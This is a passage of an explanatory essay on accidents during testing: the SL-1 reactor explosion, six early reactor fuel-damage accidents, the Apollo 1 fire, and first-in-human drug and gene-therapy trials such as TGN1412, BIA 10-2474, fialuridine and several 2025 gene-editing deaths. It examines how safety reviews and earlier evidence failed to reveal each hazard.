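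Nobody established why the rod moved so far. The board thought an accidental lift of that size extremely improbable unless the rod had stuck and then suddenly come free while someone was pulling hard. It called this explanation less implausible than the others. Rods had often failed to move freely, and a chief operator testified that the gaps around them had narrowed. He could insert a dummy rod only after several inches had been cut off it. Other witnesses said the central rod had never given trouble, but records showed that it had once failed to drop freely shortly before the accident. McLaughlin and colleagues think the poor state of the core probably had nothing to do with the explosion.

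The remaining possibility is that someone pulled the rod out deliberately. Stories later circulated of a suicide or a murder arising from a private quarrel. The board had considered sabotage and found no evidence for it. The physical evidence can't settle the question, since a rod lifted on purpose would leave the same traces as one that suddenly came free. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*, investigators asked other servicemen whether they knew that removing the central rod would make the reactor critical. They said of course they did, and that they had often talked about pulling it out if the Russians ever reached a base where they were stationed. So the crew probably knew the danger, but that doesn't show what any of the three men intended that night.

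Critics of the suicide story object that it shifts blame from the reactor's design to men who could no longer defend themselves. The board's findings support their criticism of the design. Nothing mechanical limited how far or how fast a person could lift the central rod, and the written procedure did not explain the danger of lifting it. The neutron instruments were off during the work, and nobody was in the control room. A report on the missing boron had recommended ending the regular fuel inspections and continuing to run the reactor. The Commission's independent safety reviewers were not routinely required to look at SL-1 again after the first design review.

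The board said that a careful operator would have stopped the reactor for a full review before the accident. It expressly cleared the military crew, as a group, of responsibility. It placed the immediate responsibility on Combustion Engineering and a share on the Commission's own managers, who had known about all these weaknesses. A motive, if there was one, would explain why the rod was moved but would not excuse a design in which one man could destroy the reactor by pulling it. A later design rule addressed this fault.

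The board also remarked that everyone had treated lifting the rods as a routine job, which suggests that SL-1 was past its test phase. Other records suggest that it was still being tested. Late in 1960 the Commission's Idaho office turned down a proposal to run SL-1 at 8.5 megawatts but allowed up to 4.7, so the contractor was still exploring how high it could raise the reactor's power. The reactor had also used only about 40 per cent of its first core. Either way, the accident gave engineers data that the tests had not. General Electric's *Additional Analysis of the SL-1 Excursion* (1962) describes a continuing effort to build a mathematical model of such power bursts, partly from measurements, and reports only "some success" in applying it to earlier experiments.

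### Overheated fuel at six other reactors

Between 1952 and 1969, fuel melted or burned at six other early reactors in North America and Switzerland. No one is known to have died at the time. Some of these accidents, like SL-1, are hard to classify as testing accidents. NRX, at Chalk River in Ontario, had been used for research since 1947. The others were experimental reactors or prototypes at various stages.

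| Reactor | Date | Fuel damage | Radioactive release | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRX, Canada | December 1952 | core beyond repair | about 10,000 curies carried into the basement by water | none; staff doses apparently low |
| EBR-I, Idaho | November 1955 | nearly half the core melted | trace amounts in the air | none |
| Sodium Reactor Experiment, California | July 1959 | 13 of 43 fuel elements | gases vented to the air; amount disputed | none reported |
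| Westinghouse Testing Reactor, Pennsylvania | April 1960 | one element melted | mainly into the cooling system | none |
| Fermi 1, Michigan | October 1966 | two fuel assemblies partly melted | kept inside the plant | none |
| Lucens, Switzerland | January 1969 | one element destroyed | almost all kept in its cavern | none |

A curie is an older unit of radioactivity, equal to 37 billion decays a second.

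At NRX, operator errors and faults in the safety circuits pushed the reactor above critical. The power was levelling off at about 20 megawatts, which the reactor could probably have withstood, but the operators had reduced the cooling water to several fuel rods for an experiment, and that water began to boil. The reactor used heavy water to slow the neutrons, while the ordinary cooling water absorbed some of them, so losing cooling water raised the power further. The operators stopped the reaction by dumping the heavy water, after the power had been above one megawatt for less than 70 seconds. About a million gallons of contaminated cooling water ran into the basement, and repairs took more than a year.

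EBR-I, the Experimental Breeder Reactor, had already met its main goals, including generating electricity for its own building. In its final experiment, the team deliberately stopped the coolant to study an effect that made the power rise faster as the fuel heated. The fuel rods bowed slightly inwards, bringing the uranium closer together. To shut down the reactor, an operator mistakenly started the slow motor-driven control rods instead of dropping part of the uranium blanket around the core, which would have worked at once. The correct shutdown followed within about two seconds, but by then the fuel was melting. Nobody realised immediately that the core was damaged. Later calculations suggested that without any shutdown the reactor would have released perhaps two and a half times as much energy, still without a violent explosion.

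The Sodium Reactor Experiment, near Los Angeles, used liquid sodium as its coolant. An organic fluid that cooled a pump seal leaked into the sodium and broke down into a tarry deposit, which blocked some of the cooling channels. On 13 July 1959 the power rose unexpectedly and the operators shut the reactor down. They could not find the cause, but they restarted the reactor and ran it for nearly two more weeks before discovering the damaged fuel. The company that ran the reactor reported a small release of radioactive gases through the stack. Later analysts have argued that iodine and caesium may have escaped as well, but the sparse measurements from the time make this hard to settle.

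Nine months later, operators near Pittsburgh made a similar misjudgement. The Westinghouse Testing Reactor was preparing to run at higher power, and the operators wanted to see how boiling would affect it. They reset the safety circuits to allow a third of the normal coolant flow. During the test, the power suddenly fell from 38 to 17 megawatts for no apparent reason. One fuel element had probably melted and blocked its own channels. The operators pulled the control rods out to restore the power, and the radiation alarms began about five minutes after the drop. Tardiff reports that the cause remained uncertain but was most likely a flaw in the bond between the fuel and its metal cover. Inspectors re-examined about a hundred unused elements from the same batch and found dozens of defects.

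At Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, a loose zirconium plate blocked coolant flow to part of the core. Builders had added the plates late as a safety measure, to spread molten fuel in a meltdown. At Lucens, a small gas-cooled reactor in a rock cavern, moisture collected during a shutdown and corroded the fuel's magnesium covers, and the debris narrowed a cooling channel. When the reactor restarted, a fuel element overheated, caught fire and burst its pressure tube. The operators sealed the cavern, and the reactor never ran again.

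In five of these six accidents, a small part of the core lost cooling while the rest ran roughly normally. Instruments that measured the whole core therefore gave only ambiguous signs of trouble, which operators tended to take for an equipment fault or a nuisance to correct. Restarting the reactor in California and restoring power in Pennsylvania made the damage worse. At Fermi 1 and the Oak Ridge solution tank, equipment added for safety helped cause the accident, so a design review that checked only whether each safeguard worked as intended would have passed both.

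Testing also removed protections that the reactors had in normal operation. The NRX staff had cut the cooling to some rods, the EBR-I team had stopped the coolant, and the Westinghouse team had relaxed the limits on flow. These choices were hard to avoid, because studying a reactor at low flow requires lowering the flow. But with less protection, a mistake that would usually have been harmless damaged the fuel.

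The accidents were mild for the public partly because these reactors were small. A core's stock of radioactive material grows with its power and with the time it has run, and all six were far below the 3,200 megawatts of heat that a Chernobyl reactor was designed to produce. Shielding and distance protected the operators of the other reactors, but the SL-1 crew were standing on top of theirs, and its low rating of 3 megawatts did not protect them.

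## The Apollo 1 fire

Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee died on 27 January 1967 in a fire inside the first Apollo spacecraft intended to carry people, less than four weeks before its planned launch. The spacecraft stood on its rocket at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, but the rocket held no fuel and the astronauts were only rehearsing. Like the men at SL-1, they were too close to the danger to escape, because they were strapped inside. The fullest account is NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, completed that April and named for the mission's official designation.

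### A rehearsal without fuel

The "plugs-out" test was named after the umbilicals, the cables and hoses that connect a spacecraft to the ground. The crew and ground staff were to go through a shortened countdown, disconnect the umbilicals at a simulated lift-off, and run the spacecraft on simulated fuel-cell power. Engineers wanted to confirm that the spacecraft and rocket worked together and that pulling the plugs caused no electrical interference. At the end, the astronauts were to practise getting out without help. They had asked for this in September 1966 because a later rehearsal would use a fuelled rocket and officials had already rated that rehearsal hazardous, whereas planners considered the plugs-out test safe.

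On 31 October they changed the test again. They dropped a piece of equipment that would have got in the way of closing the hatch, which let them run the test as on launch day, with the crew aboard, the hatch shut and the cabin full of oxygen. The astronauts had already worked under these conditions in an altitude chamber, which imitates the low pressure of space, and NASA rated all altitude chamber tests as hazardous. But on the launch pad, officials routinely rated tests as hazardous only if they involved fuelled vehicles, certain dangerous propellants, very cold liquids, high-pressure tanks or live explosive devices. The plugs-out test involved none of these.

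The centre's safety office did not review the new version of the plugs-out procedure. It had classed the version for an earlier, uncrewed spacecraft as non-hazardous. North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, had to resubmit the procedure only if a change made the work hazardous, so in practice the office would review a change only if the planners had already recognised a danger.

### Twenty-five seconds

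Once the astronauts were in their seats, technicians closed the hatch and replaced the air in the cabin with pure oxygen. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, calls this a standing procedure. The cabin pressure was 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), higher than the 14.7 psi outside so that engineers could check for leaks. The cabin then held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air, and more than three times as much as it would have held in orbit, where the planned pressure was 5 psi. The cabin also contained no nitrogen, which slows a fire by absorbing heat.

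The cabin contained a lot of combustible material, including Velcro strips and nylon nets that kept dropped objects out of the equipment. Some of this material was there only for the ground test. Nobody had set rules for placing combustible items so that a fire would not spread between them.

The rehearsal went slowly. Grissom noticed a sour smell in his oxygen supply, and the controllers stopped the countdown for more than an hour to take a sample of it. Later his microphone stuck open, and ground stations had trouble hearing the crew and one another. At 6:20 p.m. the controllers were holding the countdown at ten minutes before the simulated launch while they tried to fix the communications. The Board found no link between the fire and either the smell or the communications problems.

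The times in the table come from the Board and from *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' report on its separate review.

| Time from the first report of fire | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds before | brief disturbance in the spacecraft's electrical power |
| 0 (6:31 p.m.) | an astronaut reports a fire |
| 7 seconds | the fire becomes intense |
| 15 seconds | the cabin bursts |
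| 18 seconds | voice and data signals stop |
| 25 seconds | the cabin atmosphere is lethal |
| about 1 minute | technicians start trying to remove the hatches |
| about 5 minutes | all three hatches are open |
| about 9 minutes | the first firemen arrive |
| about 12 minutes | the first doctors arrive |

The flames climbed the nets and spread across the ceiling, dropping burning nylon. The heat raised the pressure until the cabin burst at 29 psi or more. The escaping gas then drew the fire across the cabin for several seconds. Once most of the oxygen was gone, the fire smouldered and produced carbon monoxide. The astronauts died of asphyxia from toxic gases, with burns as a contributing cause. Doctors estimated that they lost consciousness within 15 to 30 seconds after the first spacesuit failed, and that nobody could have revived them more than about four minutes after that.

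The innermost hatch opened inwards, so pressure in the cabin held it shut. Before the fire, the excess pressure of 2 psi pushed on each square foot of the hatch with almost 300 pounds of force. By the time the cabin burst, the force was about 2,000 pounds per square foot. Even without any excess pressure, removing the hatch took at least 90 seconds. Grissom was supposed to begin the emergency procedure by opening a vent, but flames probably kept him from reaching it. NASA estimated that opening the vent would have delayed the bursting by less than a second. White's harness was still buckled, as the procedure for opening the hatch required, and people watching the hatch window on a television monitor thought they saw him reaching for the handle.

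When the cabin burst, flames spread into the surrounding structure. The technicians ran, fearing an explosion, and then came back with fire extinguishers. Their gas masks were made for toxic fumes and were inadequate for thick smoke, so they worked by touch and took turns going out to breathe. Doctors later treated 27 men for smoke inhalation, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a historical account of the accident.

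No fire, rescue or medical team was standing by, because nobody had rated the test as hazardous. A team could not have opened the hatch before the astronauts lost consciousness, but with suitable masks it might have reached them while doctors still had some chance of reviving them. Kurt Debus, the director of Kennedy Space Center, told Congress that the fire moved too fast for any rescue to have helped.

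### An unidentified spark

Investigators spent two months taking the spacecraft apart, removing more than a thousand items and examining individual wires under magnification, but they never identified the source of ignition. The Board thought the most likely cause was an electric arc near the floor to the left of Grissom's seat, close to the equipment that controlled the cabin's oxygen and cooling. A power cable there ran under the edge of a small metal door, which could have worn through the cable's insulation, but the fire had destroyed both the cable and the edge of the door. The insulation was Teflon, which resists fire well but wears through easily. Circuit breakers would have acted too slowly to prevent an arc.

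Leaking coolant was another possible cause. Workers had recorded six leaks or spills, and the coolant leaves a residue that conducts electricity and can burn. The Board found no firm evidence that coolant started the fire. An executive at North American suggested that Grissom had scuffed a wire while moving about, but a congressional committee rejected the idea, and Frank Borman, an astronaut on the Board, said that investigators had found nothing to support it. Like the stories about the SL-1 crew, this theory would have shifted attention from the design to someone who had died in the accident.

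Since it could not name the spark, the Board listed six conditions that had led to the disaster:

- a sealed cabin filled with oxygen under pressure
- combustible materials spread widely through the cabin
- power wiring that was easily damaged
- fragile pipes carrying a coolant that could burn and corrode
- poor means of escape for the crew
- poor arrangements for rescue and medical help

These conditions explain the deaths even if the exact source of the spark is unknown, since many different electrical faults could have started much the same fire. A later test fire in a full-scale copy of the cabin closely matched the course of the real one.

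The poor state of the spacecraft made an electrical fault more likely. When North American delivered it to Kennedy in August 1966, 113 significant engineering changes were still unfinished, and another 623 followed. According to American Spacecraft, as many workers as could fit inside the cabin repeatedly replaced equipment. The Board found badly installed wiring and a wrench socket that someone had left behind. It also reported that technicians could damage the coolant pipes by bumping them or using them as handholds.

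Six of the Board's eight members worked for NASA. One ran spacecraft operations at Kennedy and another directed engineering at the Houston centre that managed the spacecraft, so both were investigating work close to their own. The Senate committee nevertheless judged the review objective because it criticised NASA so severely. The investigation gives strong evidence of how officials came to overlook a hazard, because it relies on procedures, revisions and test rules whose dates are known. Like other investigations of a single accident, it cannot show how often such tests would end in a fire.

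### Why earlier success misled

According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, NASA officials' only explanation for not rating the test as hazardous was that they believed they had eliminated every source of ignition. Because the engineers did not expect a fire, they also accepted a slow hatch and left out a fire extinguishing system. There were other reasons for both decisions, since a quick-release hatch might open by accident in space and some extinguishers gave off toxic fumes. But the crew's safety then depended on there being no spark anywhere in a cabin full of electrical wiring.

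Experience seemed to support this confidence. The earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used pure oxygen in flight and on the launch pad without a cabin fire. Grissom's spacecraft had been filled with oxygen above normal air pressure four times in the altitude chamber, for a total of 6 hours and 15 minutes, about two and a half times as long as in the fatal test. American Spacecraft gives this as a reason for the non-hazardous rating. Borman told senators that NASA had more than 3,000 hours of testing experience, and that he himself breathed pure oxygen whenever he flew his jet.

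The four chamber runs were weaker evidence than they seemed. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of fire, all four would still have passed safely about two times in three. Thousands of hours of earlier experience were better evidence that sparks were rare, but they came partly from simpler spacecraft with hatches that opened quickly. They also gave no evidence of what would happen after a spark, because no fire had started in the spacecraft. Debus testified that his staff had considered the possibility of a fire but had no idea how fast or violent it would be. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo programme, reaches a similar conclusion about the engineers.

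Some of the safety evidence also came from tests at the wrong pressure. Overheated Teflon wires had not started a lasting fire in pure oxygen at 5 psi, the pressure planned for orbit, but the pressure on the launch pad was more than three times as high. *The Apollo 1 Fire* (Campbell, 2017), a fiftieth-anniversary article that was not peer-reviewed, traces the same weakness to the Mercury programme. Mercury's designers knew that oxygen increased the risk of fire, so they kept the total pressure as low as possible, but this protection was missing on the launch pad. Campbell found no published studies of the fire risk of pure oxygen above normal air pressure.

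### The earlier fires and warnings

Several fires had already broken out in oxygen-rich test chambers. Campbell counts four in American military tests with people inside during the late 1950s and early 1960s. Three of these tests were of atmospheres planned for Mercury or Gemini, and their crews escaped, some with burns. In 1962, for example, an Air Force colonel and a colleague narrowly escaped from a chamber at Brooks Air Force Base in Texas while testing the Gemini spacesuit. In the two years before the Apollo 1 accident, three more fires broke out during tests of Apollo life-support equipment with nobody inside. A chamber fire had also killed a trainee Soviet cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, in 1961, but the Soviet Union kept it secret.

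American Spacecraft's list differs and includes a 1965 fire at a Navy diving unit in Washington. Neither source gives the number of chamber tests that ended without a fire, so the lists cannot be used to calculate how often fires occurred. NASA knew of at least some of these fires. In 1963 three authors discussed two fires during NASA's own tests of the oxygen atmosphere. They argued that any atmosphere people can breathe will support a fire, and that adding another gas would not reduce the risk enough to matter.

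Others disagreed. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, warned in a review written for NASA that most fabrics, even supposedly flameproof ones, would burn violently in the spacecraft's oxygen, and he advised against having combustible materials aboard. That year Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American itself, wrote that pure oxygen was especially dangerous on the launch pad, and that nobody had a way to fight a fire in it. Navy researchers recommended no more than 40 per cent oxygen. After a 1965 symposium on test chambers, the magazine editor Ronald Newswald predicted that the first space casualty would happen on the ground, though he was thinking of other hazards.

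Other warnings concerned the quality of the work. In December 1965, a NASA team led by Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, sharply criticised North American's management. Thomas Baron, a quality inspector at the company, complained of poor workmanship and unauthorised departures from procedure, and a senior official at Kennedy received a copy of his 57-page report the day before the fire. American Spacecraft concludes that none of the faults he reported was serious enough to cause a disaster. This conclusion is uncertain because nobody knows what caused the spark. Two senators raised a similar objection to NASA's claim that the problems Phillips found had nothing to do with the fire.

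The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Baron filed so many complaints that his department ran out of forms, and one engineer joked that acting on all of them would have delayed the Moon landing until 2069. The failure to act on the oxygen warnings is harder to excuse, since they described the hazard and Hendel named the place. The schedule may have been part of the reason. James Webb, the head of NASA, later testified that some of the changes made after the fire, such as removing combustible materials, used knowledge that NASA already had but could not have applied earlier without a major delay.

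Within days of the Apollo fire, two airmen died in another pure-oxygen fire, in a chamber at Brooks, the base where the colonel had escaped a fire five years earlier. NASA later classified every test in pure oxygen as hazardous.

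## First trials of new drugs in people

Drug researchers treat every first-in-human trial as risky. They begin with a dose they expect to have little or no effect, watch the volunteers closely and raise the dose in steps. Serious harm is rare. When it has happened, sometimes the animals used in earlier tests lacked the biology that made the drug dangerous in people, or the damage appeared late, or the clinic dosed several people before it knew how the first had reacted.

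### How researchers choose the first dose

Researchers give rising doses to animals of at least two species to find the highest dose that causes no detectable harm, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). Small animals clear most drugs faster for their weight than people do, so researchers use body surface area to convert the NOAEL to an equivalent human dose. They divide the dose per kilogram by about 12 for mice, 6 for rats and 3 for monkeys, then divide the result by a safety factor, normally at least 10.

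This method works only if the animal responds to the drug roughly as a person would. Alternatively, researchers can use the drug's effect on human cells to estimate the lowest concentration at which it would begin to act in people, and set the first dose near that level. European guidelines adopted this approach after the London trial described below.

A clinic can also stagger the doses so that fewer volunteers receive a harmful one. It gives the drug to one person, waits, and gives it to the others only if nothing goes wrong. The wait has to be longer than the time the drug takes to cause symptoms. If symptoms take an hour and the clinic doses someone every ten minutes, about six more people will have had the drug before the first one falls ill.

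### TGN1412

The German company TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody that binds to CD28. CD28 is a protein on the surface of T cells, which direct much of the immune response. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that a T cell normally needs two signals to become active. One comes from a fragment of a germ or other foreign substance, and the other comes through CD28. TGN1412 stimulated CD28 so strongly that the faint background signal T cells always receive was enough to activate them.

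Developers wanted such a powerful drug because in rodents it mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells. They hoped to use it to treat rheumatoid arthritis and a form of leukaemia.

Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight. Correcting for surface area gives an equivalent human dose of about 16 milligrams per kilogram, and dividing by a safety factor of 10 gives 1.6. TeGenero chose a starting dose of 0.1, one five-hundredth of the monkey dose, so the safety margin looked large.

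By a rough calculation, however, the first dose would have occupied roughly 90 per cent of the CD28 it could reach. The occupied fraction is *C*/(*C* + *K*), where *C* is the drug's concentration and *K*, about 1.9 nanomolar, is the concentration that fills half the sites. A 70-kilogram man would receive 7 milligrams in about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, a concentration of about 19 nanomolar. Occupying only 10 per cent would have taken about a hundredth of that dose.

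The contract research company Parexel ran the trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London on 13 March 2006. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo, with infusions about ten minutes apart. The first symptoms came after about an hour, when the clinic had already treated nearly everyone.

All six men on the drug developed a cytokine storm, a surge in the proteins that immune cells use to signal to other cells. One of these proteins, TNF-alpha, rose within an hour. According to *Immunopathogenesis and treatment of cytokine storm in COVID-19*, the men then had sudden fever, shock, lung and kidney failure, and disordered blood clotting. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that they were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours. All six survived, but some had permanent injuries, including one man who lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

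Waiting two hours after the first infusion would probably have confined the injuries to one man, but it would not have protected him, because the starting dose was too high.

### Why the earlier tests missed it

Immunologists needed about six years to work out why the animals had not reacted. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's development, suggests that a subtle difference between monkey and human CD28 may have made the antibody far more potent in people. Later work focused more on which cells carry CD28. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, the cytokine storm came from effector memory T cells, which have been exposed to a germ before and can release cytokines quickly. These cells carry CD28 in people but not in the monkeys used for testing, so the drug could bind to CD28 in a monkey without reaching the type of cell that caused the harm in people.

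Tests in rodents misled the developers for different reasons. The animals' regulatory T cells multiplied and quickly suppressed the general activation, and laboratory mice raised in clean cages also have few effector memory cells.

Tests on human blood cells also failed to reveal the danger. The developers had added the antibody in solution, where it provoked little response. In the body, the stem of an antibody can attach to Fc receptors on neighbouring cells, which hold several antibodies in place and pull the CD28 molecules together. *Living in LALA land?*, a 2024 review of antibody design, concludes that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of Fc receptors. When laboratories later fixed TGN1412 to a plastic surface, human blood cells released large amounts of cytokines. Other researchers got a similar response by first growing the cells packed closely together, as they are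 in tissue.

The monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, a weak warning sign that the developers did not treat as a reason for more caution. In a later trial in Russia, volunteers received the same antibody under another name, starting at a thousandth of the London dose. They had no cytokine storm, and their blood showed signs of the regulatory response the developers had wanted.

### BIA 10-2474

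The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474 to treat pain and anxiety, among other conditions. It blocks an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Biotrial, a contract research company, tested the drug on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France.

The trial followed the usual order. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that volunteers first took single doses of up to 100 milligrams without serious harm. New groups then took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 milligrams a day for ten days. In January 2016, six men in the next group began taking 50 milligrams a day and two began taking a placebo.

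On the evening of the fifth day, one man went to hospital with neurological symptoms. The next morning the clinic gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man died a week after he was admitted. Four others had neurological symptoms. The sixth man had none, but doctors kept him under observation. Scans showed bleeding and damage deep in the brain.

French government inspectors found no fault serious enough to have made the trial unlawful from the start, but they criticised what Biotrial did after the first man fell ill. It dosed the others without first checking his condition or telling them he was ill so that they could reconsider taking part, and it was slow to inform the authorities. Experts convened by the French medicines agency also objected to the dose increases. The drug blocked nearly all the FAAH at a few milligrams, so a jump from 20 to 50 milligrams could add little benefit.

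The first suspected cause was the blocking of FAAH itself. Regulators halted trials of similar drugs, including a social anxiety trial that was on hold from January to December 2016, according to *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279*. But hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm, which was strong evidence against this explanation. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that the American and European regulators both concluded that BIA 10-2474 had caused the harm by acting on something other than its intended target.

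The leading hypothesis is that at high doses the drug also blocked several enzymes that nerve cells use to process fats. In laboratory tests, BIA 10-2474 inhibited such enzymes in human cells, while a safer drug of the same class did not. This makes the hypothesis plausible but does not prove that blocking these enzymes caused the bleeding. Simple accumulation of the drug cannot be the whole explanation, because the previous group had taken a total of 200 milligrams over ten days without serious harm, and the man who died had taken 250 milligrams over five. The higher daily dose or an individual vulnerability may have mattered more than the total.

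The animal results are hard to interpret. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a 2026 review, describes deaths in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys as experimenters raised the dose towards the highest the animals could tolerate. Some animals were weak and uncoordinated even at lower doses. These signs suggest that the drug affected the nervous system, but many drugs cause them at high doses, and they did not show that people would suffer brain haemorrhages.

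### Fialuridine

Fialuridine, a treatment for hepatitis B, had toxic effects that appeared too late for short trials to detect. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* reports that four trials in people before the disastrous 1993 trial had identified no toxicity. In the 1993 trial, 15 patients were to take the drug for six months.

For the first eight weeks of the fialuridine trial, virus levels fell and patients had few side effects. By the thirteenth week, the researchers had to stop the trial. Peltz and Glenn report in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* that seven patients developed liver and pancreatic failure and a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants. Some of the seven became seriously ill after they had stopped taking the drug.

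Fialuridine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. The virus uses it in place of the real one, which disrupts the copying of viral DNA. But mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, have their own DNA and their own copying enzyme, and that enzyme also used fialuridine. The mitochondria gradually lost working DNA, and the liver cells failed once too little was left.

Earlier patients had also died after taking the drug. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* describes 67 patients who took it for two to four weeks and showed no liver damage during treatment. Within six months, three of them had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis. Hepatitis B also destroys the liver, so doctors could attribute these deaths to the disease. Investigators reconsidered them as possible cases of delayed poisoning only after the 1993 trial. A placebo group might have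 revealed the difference sooner, although four deaths among 67 seriously ill patients would still have been hard to interpret.

Tests in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had not revealed the danger. The best explanation for the rodent results is that rodent mitochondria lack a protein that carries fialuridine into human mitochondria. This does not explain the results in dogs and monkeys. Experimenters gave monkeys a closely related compound for 90 days, at about four times the patients' highest daily dose after adjusting for body surface area, and found no significant damage. Two decades after the trial, Peltz and Glenn gave fialuridine to mice whose livers contained human cells, and the mice developed acute liver failure. A test in such mice could have revealed the danger, but nobody had them in 1993.

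### Gene therapy

Gene therapies use modified viruses, called vectors, to carry genetic material into a patient's cells. One treatment can contain trillions of virus particles, and doctors cannot remove them if the patient reacts badly.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs controlled his illness, so he had little to gain from the trial. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* notes that he volunteered because what researchers learned might help others.

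The trial had six dose groups of three or four people, and the highest dose was 300 times the lowest. Gelsinger received the highest dose, delivered into the artery that supplies the liver. He had a severe immune reaction within a day and died of multiple organ failure four days after the dose. According to *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects*, another participant survived the same dose. Groups this small can easily miss a dangerous reaction. If a dose would kill one person in five, a group of three would have no deaths about half the time.

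*CRISPR Gene Therapy* reports that mice had responded well to the treatment, but two rhesus monkeys had died with similar liver damage. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found that the researchers had failed to report important safety information, enrolled ineligible patients and not obtained properly informed consent. *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy* adds that critics pointed to the researchers' financial interest in a positive result. The animal evidence was incomplete, but it was better than the evidence for TGN1412, and people failed to act on it.

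The best documented recent death is that of a six-year-old girl at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, who in March 2025 became the first person to receive gene editing aimed at the brain. She had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a developmental disorder caused in her case by a single wrong letter of DNA. Her parents helped fund the treatment. Borrell (2026) revealed her death more than a year later in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*.

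In one trial of brain-directed gene editing, the editing machinery was too large for one virus, so the team divided it between two and injected both into the patient's spinal fluid. Both viruses had to reach the same nerve cell, which made it harder to use a low dose. She died seven days later of thrombotic microangiopathy, in which clots block the smallest blood vessels and damage organs such as the kidneys. Palmgren's *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death* (2026) reports that the hospital's ethics committee judged the death "definitely related" to the treatment. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Gene therapy trial characterised by hype and hubris* attributes the death to the massive dose of virus and inadequate suppression of her immune system, not to the editing.

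In November 2026, Shanghai's investigators published their findings on the death of a girl in a gene therapy trial, and City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* (2026) gives the sequence of events. The ethics committee approved the trial on 2 January 2025 without the extra safety material it had requested. In February, the research team completed its report on a safety study in four monkeys, which had found moderate to severe liver damage in every animal and kidney injury in one. The team did not promptly pass these findings to the doctor leading the clinical study. The girl received the injection on 24 March, so there had been several weeks in which the trial could have been stopped.

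Accounts differ on how much the parents knew. Gemma Marfany, a geneticist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An investigation alleges that the death of a girl in China*, says that nobody told them the monkey results, but Live Science reports that they heard about the animal studies. The parents say the consent form never mentioned death, while the investigators found that it listed serious complications but did not emphasise the risk of dying. The investigators found that members of the research team had accepted money and gifts from the family, worth about 1.06 million yuan in total. The city dismissed two researchers.

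Capsida, a California company, had much more reassuring animal data for CAP-002, its experimental treatment for a severe form of childhood epilepsy. The treatment's vector could pass from the blood into the brain. The first child treated died in September 2025. Eid (2026), in *Capsida's Trailblazing Moment*, reports that the child's brain had swollen within days, although the FDA had cleared the trial and the monkey safety study had found no harmful tissue changes. The monkeys were adults, and children's immune systems can react differently.

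Eid, who designs similar vectors and holds patents in the field, suspects ADAM15, the protein the vector uses to cross into the brain. ADAM15 can make blood vessels leakier during inflammation. She hypothesizes that the large viral dose set off an immune reaction that built up over several days, and that ADAM15 then weakened the barrier around the brain. The underlying disease can also cause sudden death, and the autopsy did not establish why the brain swelled. Capsida said in May 2026 that the hospital had declined to share the tissue samples, according to STAT's *Capsida says it still doesn’t know what caused gene therapy death*.

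A boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, also died after gene editing in China in August 2025. He was the fourth and last participant in the trial and received a high dose. The Straits Times' *Child died in Chinese biotech firm’s gene editing trial* (2026) reports that HuidaGene, the treatment's developer, attributed the death to lung failure during a severe immune reaction. A man with the same disease had died of lung and heart failure in a single-patient American trial in 2022. According to AJMC, other people had received the same dose of the vector he received without this reaction, so differences between patients may be part of the danger.

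### Three failures that need different precautions

The table compares how quickly the harm appeared with what the animals had shown.

| Trial | First serious harm | People harmed | Animal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGN1412, 2006 | about an hour | six injured | weak cytokine release in monkeys |
| BIA 10-2474, 2016 | fifth day of dosing | one dead, four ill | deaths and poor coordination at high doses |
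| Fialuridine, 1993 | 9 to 13 weeks | five dead, two transplants | no warning in four species |
| Gelsinger, 1999 | within a day | one dead | similar fatal liver damage in two monkeys |
| Shanghai, 2025 | within a week | one dead | liver damage in all four monkeys |
| CAP-002, 2025 | within days | one dead | no harmful tissue changes in monkeys |

Staggering the doses would have helped most in London, where the reaction was fast and the gap between volunteers was short. In Rennes, one volunteer would have had to start about a week before the others, and the clinic would have had to stop dosing as soon as he fell ill. For fialuridine, the first patient would have had to start at least three months before the others, and the doctors would still have had to tell poisoning by the drug apart from hepatitis.

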